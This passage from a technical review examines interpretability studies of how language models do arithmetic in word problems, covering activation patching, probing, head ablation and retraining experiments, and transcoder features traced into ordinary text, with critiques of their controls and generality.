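where each term is the log-probability of the longer problem's correct answer in that run. If it is −0.2 on the longer problem, −8.2 on the shorter one and −6.6 after patching, then ρ = (−6.6 + 0.2) / (−8.2 + 0.2) = 0.8, and the model mostly behaves as if it had read the shorter problem.

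Patching before layer 22 had an effect of 1.00, but patching at layer 36 had an effect of only 0.21. Tokens after the question can still attend to the unpatched question in the layers below the patch. By layer 36, they have already received most of the information they use from the extra clause, so patching there has little effect.

In the second experiment, both problems came with the same written solution, which was correct for the shorter problem and one step short for the longer one. The researchers patched only the last token of that solution and measured whether the model was ready to give its final answer. The effect of the patch rose from 0.08 at layer 30 to 0.88 at layer 36. By layer 36, the last token held information about whether another step was needed.

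Qu and Gomes attribute these effects to the operation alone, but the pairs also differ in their numbers. The harmless clause contains no digits, while the extra clause in the phone problem contains 25 and $0.30. The effects at later tokens may therefore reflect the new numbers as well as the new operation. The second experiment also measures something coarser than a plan, since a model could detect that a solution is unfinished without representing what comes next.

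A separate experiment on the numbers makes the first of these concerns less serious. The researchers patched between instances of the same template, which differ only in their numbers. Across 1,387 pairs from 99 templates, patching the question had an effect of 0.62 at layer 39 and 0.26 at layer 40. So the model reads much of the information about numbers from the question later than it reads the information about the extra clause. When the model answered directly and the researchers patched only the token before the answer, the effect rose from 0.12 at layer 39 to 0.48 at layer 40. Patching only the attention output at layer 40 had an effect of 0.32, and patching only the MLP output had almost none. Attention therefore carries the numbers to the answer position, as it does in bare sums.

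Both studies include Qwen2.5-14B, so we can compare one-step stories with templated GSM8K in the same model. In the stories, Cheng and colleagues place the operation at about layers 29 to 32 and the start of the calculation at layer 36. On GSM-Symbolic, Qu and Gomes find that planning ends at layer 31 and that the numbers arrive at layer 37. The calculation can't start before the numbers arrive, but the one-layer discrepancy could come from different ways of numbering layers. The agreement is encouraging because the two teams used different problems and methods, but it concerns only depth. Neither team tested whether the model uses the same heads for both kinds of text.

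### Keeping templates apart

GSM-Symbolic has 50 instances of each template, which makes it easy for a probe to succeed for the wrong reason. If problems about ducks always require subtraction and multiplication, for example, a probe could learn to predict the operators from the ducks, without using any information about operators.

A probe that had only learned to recognize the 75 template stories would look nearly perfect on an ordinary test set. Each template has 16 solved instances, so when a random fifth of the problems is held out, almost every test problem has other instances of its template in the training set. Qu and Gomes therefore used template-disjoint testing, which puts all instances of a template on the same side of the split. A probe trained on a story about ducks, for example, then has to find the operators in one about phone calls. This test still provides little evidence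 about text outside the benchmark, since all the templates come from GSM8K.

Qu and Gomes average their results on whole problems within each template and then across templates. They compute confidence intervals by resampling templates instead of instances, which accounts for the design effect.

The length-matched clauses rule out shifts in token position as an explanation for the patching effects. Without them, a longer problem would also shift the positions of later tokens, and a patch could have an effect for that reason alone. The padding lowered accuracy with chain of thought only slightly, from 95.0 percent on the original problems to 93.4 percent on the padded ones.

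Qu and Gomes repeated the probe experiment with chain of thought. At the token after the written solution, information about story words still disappeared at layer 22. Information about the numbers rose less, and the answer became readable early because the solution already contained it. Before the model had written any steps, probe accuracy for story words fell only from 0.78 to 0.68, and the numbers and the answer were nearly unreadable in every layer. So the full four-stage sequence describes a model that answers immediately. When the model writes out its steps, which is how it solves most of these problems, it handles the numbers and calculations as it writes.

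### Heads that respond to irrelevant clauses

When Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant clauses to math problems, the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B's score fell from 74.6 to 18.6 percent, and the score of o1-preview, a reasoning model, fell from 92.7 to 77.4 percent. Showing Llama-3-8B eight worked solutions to the same question, with different numbers and no irrelevant clause, made little difference.

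Because that dataset is not public, Qu and Gomes made a new one. Claude Opus 4.7 suggested three clauses for each template, and they chose one that was plausibly distracting but left the answer unchanged. They also wrote neutral clauses with the same numbers, such as one saying that Oliver had a 5 on his shirt, and neutral clauses without numbers. The table shows accuracy with chain of thought.

| Clause added to the problem | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B |
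|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 85.9% |
| Neutral, without numbers | 94.1% | 85.6% |
| Neutral, with the same numbers | 89.8% | 78.3% |
| Irrelevant but distracting | 78.0% | 55.6% |

An extra number hurts performance in any context, but it hurts more when its clause seems relevant to the question. Some of these failures may come from reasonable readings of the problem, as in the 2026 rerun of the irrelevant-clause test. Qu and Gomes checked a random sample by hand but didn't check every clause for ambiguity. If a reader could reasonably leave Oliver's small kiwis out of the count, a model that subtracts them is using a different plan that isn't necessarily faulty.

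To find where the extra operation enters, the researchers took 346 pairs of problems from 25 templates that the model solved with a neutral clause but failed with a distracting one. They copied the question states from the solved version into the failed one. The effect was 1.00 before layer 22 and fell to 0.10 by layer 36. It fell over the same layers in the planning experiment, which suggests that the distracting clause changes the plan and not the later handling of the numbers.

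They then looked for the attention heads responsible, starting from the point where a solution first uses the clause. Llama-3-8B's answer to the kiwi problem has a sentence that begins "Five of the kiwis", so the target token would be "Five". For each head *h*, the score is

score(h) = Σ α(p) · w(p)

where the sum covers the clause's tokens, α(p) is how much the head attends to token *p* just before the target, and w(p) is how much the information it reads there would raise the target's logit. A positive score means that the head pushes the model towards using the clause, and a negative score means that it pushes against it. From 720 failed solutions, Qu and Gomes selected 163 heads with positive scores and 134 with negative scores, all in layers 23 to 36. They call the set compact, but it contains more than a quarter of the heads in those layers.

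| Heads | Accuracy on previously solved problems with the heads off | Failures fixed by doubling the heads' output |
|---|---|---|
| Against the clause (134) | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Towards the clause (163) | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Both (297) | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| Random heads from other layers | 0.98 | 0.19 |

Doubling the heads that counteract the clause fixed about half of the failures. Doubling random heads fixed 19 percent, so the gain specific to these heads is about 32 percentage points. As in the repair experiments of Mehrafarin and colleagues, an arbitrary disturbance can fix some failures.

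The heads that push towards the clause behave less as expected. If they caused the failures, doubling their output should make matters worse, but it fixed a third of the failures. Qu and Gomes acknowledge that the score counts only a head's direct effect on one token, whereas doubling changes the head's output throughout the solution. So we can't tell from a head's score whether strengthening it will help or hurt.

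The comparison with random heads is also limited, because those heads all come from outside layers 23 to 36. Switching off 297 random heads inside these layers might do just as much damage. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these layers matter, but weaker evidence that these particular heads do.

Doubling the heads could also spoil answers that were right. The model fails on 22 percent of the problems with distracting clauses, so fixing half of those failures would raise accuracy by about 11 points. That gain would disappear if doubling spoiled one in seven of the right answers. Qu and Gomes don't report how doubling affects right answers.

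The paper's best evidence for the planning label comes from the model's errors. Two annotators classified 60 failed solutions for each set of heads without knowing which heads were off. With the 297 selected heads off, the model read the problem correctly but chose wrong operations or left some out in 91 percent of the failures. With random heads off, the figure was 10 percent. In one problem, fog takes 398 minutes to cover every 3 miles of a 42-mile city, so it needs 5,572 minutes in all. With the selected heads off, the model worked out the time per mile and then answered 398. With the random heads off, it set up the calculation correctly but answered 5,570.

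The fixes barely carry over to smaller models. In Gemma-2-9B, doubling the two sets of heads fixed 31 and 37 percent of failures, compared with 22 percent for random heads. In Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 26 and 24 percent, compared with 21 percent for random heads. The margins of error are 7 to 10 points, so the Qwen result is indistinguishable from no effect.

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, got a larger effect from far fewer heads, but with a different kind of distraction. They put unrelated sentences such as "Computers are useful" before prompts such as "The capital of Germany is". In each of five models, they used factual questions to select about ten heads, or 1 percent of the total. Blocking these heads from attending to the added text recovered an average of 57 percent of the accuracy lost on four other tasks, and preserved most of the benefit of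 helpful context.

However, the heads that carry in unrelated text may have little to do with mistakes about which kiwis to count, because the small kiwis are part of the story. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that accuracy falls and reasoning gets longer as a distraction becomes more similar to the question.

### SVAMP and the claim about real problems

Qu and Gomes took one step towards human-written text by running their probes on SVAMP, without changing the method or the layer boundaries. They used the 861 problems that Llama-3.3-70B solved directly, and kept problems with the same story on the same side of the train-test split. Accuracy for story words that don't belong to a number fell from 0.71 to 0.51 at layer 22. Accuracy for operators was already 0.90 at that layer and reached 0.98 by layer 36. Accuracy for the numbers rose to 0.71 at layer 40, and accuracy for the answer rose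 from 0.58 at layer 40 to 0.95 at layer 80.

Only the results for story words and operators come from SVAMP problems as people wrote them. For the numbers and the answer, which make up half of the test, Qu and Gomes turned the stories into templates and filled them with new numbers, producing 3,282 variants. They needed several versions of each story to be sure that a probe was detecting a number rather than the story. They ran no patching experiments on SVAMP, so these results share the usual limits of probes.

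The same layers appeared in a task without arithmetic. Qu and Gomes asked the model questions about family relations in generated biographies, which required following links from one person to the next. Probes could read the relation words by layer 22. From layer 39 they could also begin to identify the people on the path to the answer, though accuracy was only 0.59 there and never rose above 0.66. Some of the boundaries may therefore reflect when this model generally brings information to the answer position. If so, they would be likely to appear in natural problems too, but would be weaker evidence for a mechanism specific to word problems.

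The experiments thus don't fully support the claim that the stages operate on "real" GSM8K problems. The 100 templates come from questions that people wrote, so their wording is closer to natural text than that of Cheng and colleagues, and their solutions take several steps. But every patching result depends on matched pairs of generated problems, and the models may also recognize the published stories.

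Qu and Gomes could easily test part of the claim on the original GSM8K test set, because probes for story words and operators don't need matched pairs. If Llama-3.3-70B directly solves about a quarter of the set's 1,319 problems, as it does on GSM-Symbolic, that would leave more than 300 separate stories, four times the number of templates behind the main probe results. A harder test could use the benchmark in *From Abstract to Contextual* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which embeds competition problems in realistic scenarios. A model has to work out the mathematics from the description, which is the part of the task that the first two stages are supposed to explain.

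## Removing or retraining located components and measuring benchmark accuracy

Patching requires matched pairs of problems, which natural text rarely provides. Researchers can test natural problems without such pairs by measuring benchmark accuracy. They can use templated sums to find attention heads, switch those heads off, and run the model on unmodified GSM8K problems. If the model relies on those heads for natural problems, its score should fall. They can also train only those heads and see whether the score rises.

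Removing a head that every task needs will lower the math score along with other scores. A drop is therefore evidence about arithmetic only if other abilities remain intact and removing the same number of other heads does less harm. Retraining changes what a head does, so a gain shows that the heads can help, but not that the model used them before.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, tested both removing and retraining located components. *Constructive Circuit Amplification* (Prakash, Ren and colleagues, 2025) and *Reforming the Mechanism* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) use circuits to guide retraining. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, removed attention heads that they had located on competition problems rather than templated ones.

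| Study | Components located on | Effect measured on | Control outside math | Random components as a control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Templated calculations; GSM8K in an appendix | SVAMP, GSM8K and two older collections | General-knowledge questions | Only for removal on templated sums |
| Prakash and colleagues | GSM-Symbolic | Other instances of the same templates | General-knowledge questions | No, but one run trains all components |
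| Lei and colleagues | TemplateGSM | TemplateGSM | None in the math experiment | No |
| Park and colleagues | AIME and AMC competition problems | AIME, AMC and MATH | Graduate science questions | No, but they also removed heads from other circuits |

### Heads from 36 templates, removed on SVAMP

Zhang and colleagues worked mainly with LLaMA2-7B, an open model from 2023 with 1,024 attention heads. They generated 10,000 addition problems from 36 templates and kept the ones the model answered correctly. Some templates are plain sums in symbols or words. Others are short texts, such as one about someone who has 3 apples and gains 4, or one about a war that starts in 1723 and lasts 5 years.

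To locate the heads, they used path patching, a form of activation patching that holds all other attention heads fixed. The second prompt in each pair has the same numbers but no calculation, so that "42 plus 34 is equal to" becomes "42 nothing 34 is equal to". The score of a head is

s = (patched logit − original logit) / original logit

where both logits are for the right answer. If patching lowers the logit from 20 to 17.2, then s = −0.14, which is the average effect of head 22 in layer 12. Fewer than 5 percent of heads had an effect beyond −0.05, and most of those were in layers 12 to 17. These pairs can reveal heads that respond to the operation, but also heads that merely recognize that the text asks for a calculation.

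The researchers then replaced the output of these heads with its average over the prompts that contain no calculation. Accuracy on the templated problems fell by about 70 percent, while removing heads in random order changed it by less than 2 percent. On SVAMP, a set of problems written by people, accuracy fell from 34.7 to 11.8 percent. In one problem, Danny has 12 bottle caps and finds 53 more. Without these heads, the model begins its answer with a 5 instead of a 6.

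The SVAMP result shows transfer from templates to human-written text, but Zhang and colleagues report the random control only for the templated problems. For other number formats, they give only single examples, including a three-digit sum and a sum with decimals. Another of these examples, about the war from 1723, fits one of the 36 templates, so it doesn't test transfer.

### Searching again on GSM8K

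In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues repeated the search on GSM8K itself, pairing problems with copies in which they had rewritten the question. For example, a problem about a half-full USB drive asks the solver to calculate the free gigabytes, and its partner asks the solver to describe where they are. Six of the ten most important heads were the same as on the templates, whereas two random sets of ten heads out of 1,024 would share 0.1 heads on average.

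| Heads removed | Drop on templated calculations | Drop on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The ten found on templates | 69% | Not reported |
| The ten found on GSM8K | Not reported | 65% |
| The six on both lists | 56% | 52% |
| The four found only on GSM8K | 2% | 26% |

The GSM8K drops must be relative, because LLaMA2-7B solves only 14.6 percent of the benchmark before any heads are removed. Removing the six shared heads lowers GSM8K accuracy 80 percent as much as removing all ten heads located on GSM8K. The shared heads attend mainly to numbers and operators, while the other four attend mainly to words and punctuation, such as "GB" or a full stop. Those four matter on GSM8K but hardly at all on the templates, so a study that used only templates would have missed them.

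These results suggest that the heads found on templates are an important but incomplete part of what the model uses on GSM8K. However, if the starting score is 14.6 percent, a 52 percent relative drop leaves about 7 percent, a difference of only about 100 of the 1,319 test problems. The experiment also has no random control on GSM8K.

To check general ability, the researchers tested the model on the humanities part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. It scored 42.9 percent with the heads and 42.6 percent without them. Guessing among four options would give 25 percent, so the score had room to fall. But few humanities questions require a number from the text. If the heads only carry numbers to the answer position, removing them would hurt math and leave the humanities score unchanged. Questions that ask the model to copy a number from a story, like those Stolfo and colleagues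 used, would be a better control.

### Training 32 heads

In the training test, Zhang and colleagues updated only the 32 most important heads, about 1 percent of the model's parameters. They trained these heads on problems from GSM8K, SVAMP and two older collections of word problems, AddSub and SingleEq, and used templates only to choose which heads to train. The table gives accuracy in percent for LLaMA2-7B.

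| Model | GSM8K | AddSub | SingleEq | SVAMP | MMLU | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.6 | 30.5 | 65.4 | 34.7 | 46.0 | 59.8 |
| All parameters trained | 24.6 | 53.7 | 68.2 | 50.3 | 40.5 | 54.0 |
| 32 heads trained | 27.4 | 50.6 | 69.7 | 55.8 | 46.4 | 59.6 |

Training the heads alone worked about as well on math as training the whole model, and it preserved the scores on MMLU and CSQA, a general question-answering test. The 13-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern. Training just eight heads achieved 25.4 percent on GSM8K, and going from 32 to 64 heads brought no gain.

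Without a run that trains 32 random heads, we can't tell whether the choice of heads mattered. Updating 1 percent of a model may do little harm to other abilities wherever that 1 percent is. Part of the gain may also come from learning how to write out solutions to these benchmarks, which many different heads might support.

### Amplifying a circuit on GSM-Symbolic

Prakash and colleagues included a comparison that addresses this question. They wanted to correct wrong solutions by strengthening the components that favor right ones, in four instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and OLMo families. Their more successful method has four steps:

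1. Get a right and a wrong solution to the same GSM-Symbolic problem, one from the model's most likely tokens and the other by random sampling.
2. Give the model longer and longer beginnings of the sampled solution and let it finish each one. The token that flips the final answer is the pivotal token.
3. Find the components that, when their output is doubled, make the model prefer the token leading to the right answer.
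4. Train only those components to prefer that token.

In one problem, a class has 67 fourth graders, of whom 38 are girls, and six girls are absent. A solution that continues with "but no" goes wrong, while one that continues with "but the" comes out right. For step 3, the researchers give each component a mask value *m* between 0 and 1, multiply its output by 1 + *m*, and minimize

L = logit(wrong token) − logit(right token) + λ · Σm

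The last term penalizes every component in use. With λ = 0.01, doubling a component is worthwhile only if it widens the gap in favor of the right token by more than about 0.01. To test whether this selection matters, they also skipped step 3 and let training change any component. The last column shows results for LoRA, an ordinary fine-tuning method that trains small matrices added to the model.

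| Model | Original | Selected components trained | Share selected | Any component trained | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7% | 88.1% | 0.17% | 87.5% | 85.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1% | 52.5% | 1.59% | 53.2% | 57.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2% | 78.6% | 0.44% | 78.4% | 79.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9% | 79.4% | 0.25% | 80.6% | 74.6% |

Restricting the training to the selected components made almost no difference, so the gain seems to come from training on the pivotal tokens. The restriction also doesn't explain why other abilities survived, since no score on MMLU, TriviaQA or TruthfulQA fell by more than 0.6 points with or without it. With a simpler way of choosing the tokens, the restriction did help in one case. Gemma-2-9B lost four points on TriviaQA when any component could be trained, and 0.4 when only the selected ones could.

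All the problems used to locate the components, train them and measure the gain come from GSM-Symbolic. Prakash and colleagues split each template's 50 instances into 26 for training, 4 for validation and 20 for testing, so the same story can appear in both training and testing. They then dropped from the training set any template on which the model already scored at least 80 percent. For Gemma-2-9B this left 26 templates, while the test still covered all 100. They don't report separate results for the 74 templates it didn't train on, so the published results don't show whether the gain extends to new stories.

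The researchers don't test on the original GSM8K either. The only untemplated math they test is in the science and math part of MMLU, where the score changed by −0.1 to 0.8 points. Most of those questions are nothing like GSM8K's, so this is weak evidence about transfer. The components also probably don't form an adding circuit, since the researchers checked the models' errors by hand and found that most were in the reasoning, not the arithmetic.

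### Reshaping circuits on TemplateGSM

Lei and colleagues ask whether correcting a model on one problem can fix similar problems (generality) without making it worse on others (locality). Working mainly with formal logic in Qwen2.5-3B, they found that training on one inference pattern disturbs another more when the circuits for the two patterns overlap more.

Their method, REdit, therefore changes the circuits before making the correction. For each pattern, attribution patching scores every connection in the model. Preliminary training then makes these scores more similar between instances of the same pattern and less similar between different patterns. Finally, ordinary LoRA training on a single problem makes the correction. On the easiest logic problems, reshaping the circuits before the correction raised generality from 63.8 to 74.1 percent and locality from 84.9 to 94.3 percent.

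The math experiment uses 600 problems from TemplateGSM, a collection of about 7.5 million problems that a program generated from 7,473 templates written by GPT-4. In one problem, Rosy sells 238 air fryers in April and 119 in May, and the question asks for the total. This is recognizably the clips problem, except that it states the May figure, so the solver only has to add. REdit again beat the alternatives on both measures, though every method did worse on math than on logic.

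The experiment used only templated text, and "generality" means success on other instances of the same template. Lei and colleagues treat every template as a separate reasoning pattern, so the preliminary training separates the circuits for two stories from different templates even if both need the same addition. A mechanism that served both stories would count as interference here, but it is what a transfer test looks for. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether a model normally shares its arithmetic circuits between stories.

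### Heads found on competition problems

Park and colleagues avoid the question of transfer from templates by locating heads on human-written problems from AIME and AMC, two American competitions for school students. They compare models before and after training for long written reasoning, and call heads that appear only in the later model's circuit "emergent". They then set the output of about five to ten emergent heads to zero and let the model solve whole problems.

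In each pair of prompts, one contains the opening of a reasoning model's answer, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", and the other contains the more formal opening of the earlier model's answer. Although the problems are natural, the pairs are not matched on their mathematics, so the search may find heads that control the style of the answer rather than heads that calculate.

The table shows accuracy in percent for two models trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. For comparison, the researchers also removed heads found only in the earlier model's circuit and heads found using TriviaQA, a set of factual questions.

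| Model | Heads removed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 66.2 |
| | Emergent | 26.6 | 16.6 | 59.0 |
| | Earlier model's | 30.0 | 23.3 | 53.0 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7B | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 81.9 |
| | Emergent | 53.3 | 46.6 | 78.3 |
| | Earlier model's | 53.3 | 43.3 | 83.1 |
| | TriviaQA | 50.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

A year's AIME has 30 problems, so the drop from 30.0% to 26.6% is one problem. In the smaller model, removing the emergent heads hurt AIME a little more than removing the earlier model's heads, but hurt AMC less. Removing the trivia heads ruined performance across the benchmarks, presumably because the model needs some of them for any text. In the larger model, no removal lowered an AIME score. These results give little support to the idea that the emergent heads are specific to mathematical reasoning.

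Other interventions had larger effects, but they are no easier to interpret. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, removing heads that emerged during fine-tuning on worked solutions cut the MATH score from 56.0 to 0.1 percent. This could mean that the model no longer writes coherent answers, and Park and colleagues don't report its score on any non-mathematical task. Halving the output of heads that emerged during reinforcement learning on GSM8K raised the MATH score to 63.0 percent, and multiplying their output by 1.3 also raised the score, to 60.2 percent. Each change lowered the AIME 2024 score from 13.3 to 3.3 percent. Scaling heads was similarly unpredictable when Qu and Gomes used it to repair failures on problems with irrelevant clauses.

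The results also depend on the kind of ablation. In a small trial on AMC with the 1.5B model from the table, replacing heads' outputs with their averages cut accuracy from about 60 to about 50 percent, whether the heads were emergent or the earlier model's. Park and colleagues replaced outputs with zeros instead because this separated the groups better and because a suitable average is hard to find for prompts that vary so much. They reasonably interpret a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads in some way.

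### What removing other heads does

Random controls show how easily a drop in accuracy can mislead. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports that removing a single head from a 7-billion-parameter model cut GSM8K accuracy from 68.8 to 1.4 percent. But removing one of three random heads from the early layers also lowered accuracy by 45.4 points, while removing either of the other two changed it by less than 2. An average over only these three heads would be meaningless. The paper draws no conclusion about the first head and recommends testing 10 to 20 random heads from each band of layers and checking that the model still produces answers in the right format.

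Removing many heads causes a different problem, because accuracy can fall sharply whichever heads are removed. *Thought Anchors* (2025) studies "receiver heads", which focus on a few earlier sentences in a written solution. Switching off 512 of them, over a quarter of the model's heads, lowered accuracy on MATH problems from 64.1 to 28 percent. Switching off 512 other heads lowered it to 37 percent, so about three quarters of the drop would have occurred without targeting receiver heads. Removing 128 heads from either group made no significant difference.

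Even a well-controlled effect may not be specific to one task. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) selected five heads in GPT-2 small for a copying task and compared them with 1,000 random draws of other heads. Removing the five damaged copying clearly more than removing random heads did (p = 0.001). It also damaged copying more than arithmetic, but that difference was hard to distinguish from the difference for random heads (p = 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger rerun). The paper measured log-probabilities because GPT-2 small scores 0 on the arithmetic task, so its accuracy there could not fall. LLaMA2-7B on GSM8K and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AIME both score close enough to zero for the same problem to be a concern.

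Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, work in the opposite direction, from natural problems to generated ones. They search on 100 GSM8K problems without any matched pairs. They switch off many random sets of heads, record the accuracy each time, and fit

y = Φx + ε

where *y* holds the measured accuracies, Φ records which heads were off in each run, *x* holds the effect of each head, and ε is the remaining error. The fit assumes that few heads matter and that their effects roughly add up, so it needs up to 50 times fewer runs than testing heads one by one.

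Removing the top five heads greatly reduced accuracy, by up to 60 percent, on both the full GSM8K and Arithmetic, a set of short generated calculations. Scores on general language and knowledge tests changed little. This is better evidence that the heads are specific to math than the drops Park and colleagues reported, because the method also finds "universal heads", whose removal damages many tasks at once. The results suggest that natural problems and generated calculations depend on some of the same heads, at least in the Llama and Qwen models tested. But when Bair and colleagues kept the task-specific heads and removed most of the others, the models performed poorly, so these few heads are only part of the mechanism.

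## Addition features traced into ordinary text

Nearly all the tests so far use questions written to be answered. Researchers at Anthropic instead found a component on bare sums, then looked for ordinary text in which it is active. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and applies it to addition. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines one of the components in tables and journal references. Both papers use Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

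### Features and attribution graphs

A single neuron often does several unrelated jobs, which makes its role hard to describe. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs with units that are easier to interpret. They call these units features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If a(k) stands for the feature activations at layer *k*, the imitation of the MLP output at layer *l* is

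ŷ(l) = Σ W(k→l) · a(k), summed over all layers k ≤ l

where W(k→l) holds the learned output weights. Training brings ŷ(l) close to the real MLP output and penalizes active features, so that only a few are active at once. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

Putting the transcoder in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model. It is a rough copy. For a small 18-layer test model, its most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add an error term wherever the imitation is off, and hold the attention patterns at their values in the original model. The corrected copy then reproduces the original's output exactly on that prompt. With attention and normalization fixed, the direct effect of a feature *s* on a later feature *t* is also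 a simple product:

effect = a(s) · w(s, t)

Here a(s) is the activation of *s* and w(s, t) is the strength of the connection on that prompt. An attribution graph maps these effects for one prompt and one output token. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, active features, error terms and candidate outputs. The researchers remove nodes with little influence, group similar features by hand, and test the resulting explanation by changing features in the original model.

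### Two paths to 95

To find out what a feature responds to, Ameisen and colleagues ran 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", one for each pair of *a* and *b* from 0 to 99. They plotted the feature's activity at the equals sign on a 100-by-100 grid, which they call an operand plot. The plots look much like those of the heuristic neurons in Llama-3-8B.

| Pattern in the operand plot | What the feature responds to | Example on 36 + 59 |
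|---|---|---|
| Horizontal or vertical stripes | A property of one number | One number ends in 9 |
| Regularly spaced dots | The last digits of both numbers | One ends in 6, the other in 9 |
| One blurred spot | The rough size of both numbers | About 36 plus about 60 |
| Diagonal lines | A property of the sum | The sum ends in 5 |

The features in the second and third rows work like entries in an addition table, so the researchers call them lookup table features. For "calc: 36+59=", the graph goes like this:

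1. At the tokens 36 and 59, separate features respond to each number's last digit and its approximate size.
2. At the equals sign, one path estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds a lookup feature for about 36 plus about 60, which feeds one for a sum near 92.
3. Another path fixes the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 9 feeds the lookup feature for 6 and 9, written _6 + _9, which feeds one for a sum that ends in 5.
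4. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

A third path, of intermediate precision, also contributes. None of the paths needs an explicit carry.

The lookup step is there for a mathematical reason. A feature is active when a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, say u(a) + v(b), exceeds a threshold. Suppose a feature at this stage responded to every pair that adds up to 5, and to no other pair. It would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 but not for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. However,

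[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

If both brackets on the left exceed the threshold, at least one on the right must too. The model therefore needs an intermediate step between copying the two numbers and representing their sum.

Interventions mostly agreed with the graph. When the researchers set the features for "ends in 6" to the negative of their original value, the last-digit path collapsed, the size path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98, which combines the original tens digit with the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91 instead of the 92 expected by the same logic, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits.

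Lindsey and colleagues also phrased the sum as a question, "What is 36+59?", and found that the model used the same input, lookup and sum features to answer it. When they asked the model how it got the answer, its response described the school method of carrying the one.

### Sums that the text never states

The reverse transfer test started with the _6 + _9 feature. To label features, Lindsey and colleagues collect passages from public text datasets in which each feature is active. They noticed that many of the passages for _6 + _9 contained no sum, but often had context that gave reason to expect a number ending in 5.

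| Text | The unstated sum | Number to predict | Evidence for addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of astronomical measurements | A period starts at minute 6, and earlier ones lasted 38 to 39 minutes | 45 | Reading the passage |
| Table of monthly costs | The last cost was $26,880, and costs rise by about $8,970 | $35,820 | Reading the passage |
| Reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* | The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 | 1995 | Reading, an attribution graph and interventions |

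The journal reference is the best example. In its graph, five of the features found on plain sums combine with two groups of journal features. One group responds to journals founded around 1960, and the other responds to journals whose founding year ends in 0. The lookup feature requires a 9, so the model has apparently learned to treat a founding year ending in 0 as supplying one.

The researchers then intervened in the original model. Suppressing the _6 + _9 feature had little direct effect on the output, but it changed the prediction indirectly through the sum and output features. Replacing it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as expected from 9 + 9 ending in 8.

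The cost table is weaker evidence. Adding 8,970 to 26,880 gives 35,850, not 35,820, although the thousands fit, since 26 and roughly 9 make 35. Every cost is also close to 30 percent of that month's revenue, so a model could reach 35 thousand without adding. The table may not be human-written either, since one heading contains the placeholder "NAME_1", which suggests it comes from a collection of anonymized chatbot conversations.

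### How strong the evidence is

This text is more natural than anything in GSM8K, because nobody wrote it to test arithmetic. The main weakness is how the examples were chosen. Lindsey and colleagues call the examples existence proofs and say that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They don't report how often the feature is active when no addition is taking place, or how often such additions occur without the feature.

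The two rates can differ greatly. Suppose the feature is active at 1,000 places in a corpus, and 600 of them involve adding a 6 and a 9. If the corpus contains 5,000 such additions, 60 percent of the feature's activations occur on these additions, but the feature is active in only 12 percent of the additions. Well-chosen examples would look the same whether the second rate was 12 or 90 percent.

Reading passages is also an unreliable way to measure the first rate. Ameisen and colleagues initially mistook a _6 + _9 feature for one that represents a sum ending in 5, because of the numbers that followed it in the text. An operand plot distinguishes the two, since a _6 + _9 feature covers 200 of the 10,000 cells and a feature for every sum ending in 5 would cover 1,000, but ordinary text has no such grid.

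The second rate is even harder to measure, because a transcoder may split one function across several features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. If _6 + _9 is inactive in some passage, a closely related feature may be serving the same function. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard the generalization they observe as a lower bound.

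In the journal example, the model may also be partly recalling the year, since strings like "Polymer, 36, 1995" are common in scientific papers. The swap to 1998 doesn't rule this out. The _6 + _9 feature directly raises the scores of numbers ending in 5, and its replacement presumably does the same for 8, so the swap could change the last digit of a recalled year too. The graph is better evidence because it connects the lookup feature to the volume number and the founding date. Replacing the "ends in 6" features at the volume number with "ends in 7" features would test that connection. If it holds, the lookup feature should change and the predicted year should become 1996.

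References would also suit a larger study because they come close to natural matched pairs. Volumes 26, 36 and 46 of *Polymer* all require adding a 6 and a 9, while volume 37 requires adding a 7 and a 9. A researcher could collect real references to each volume and count how often the expected feature is active.

### What the replacement model leaves out

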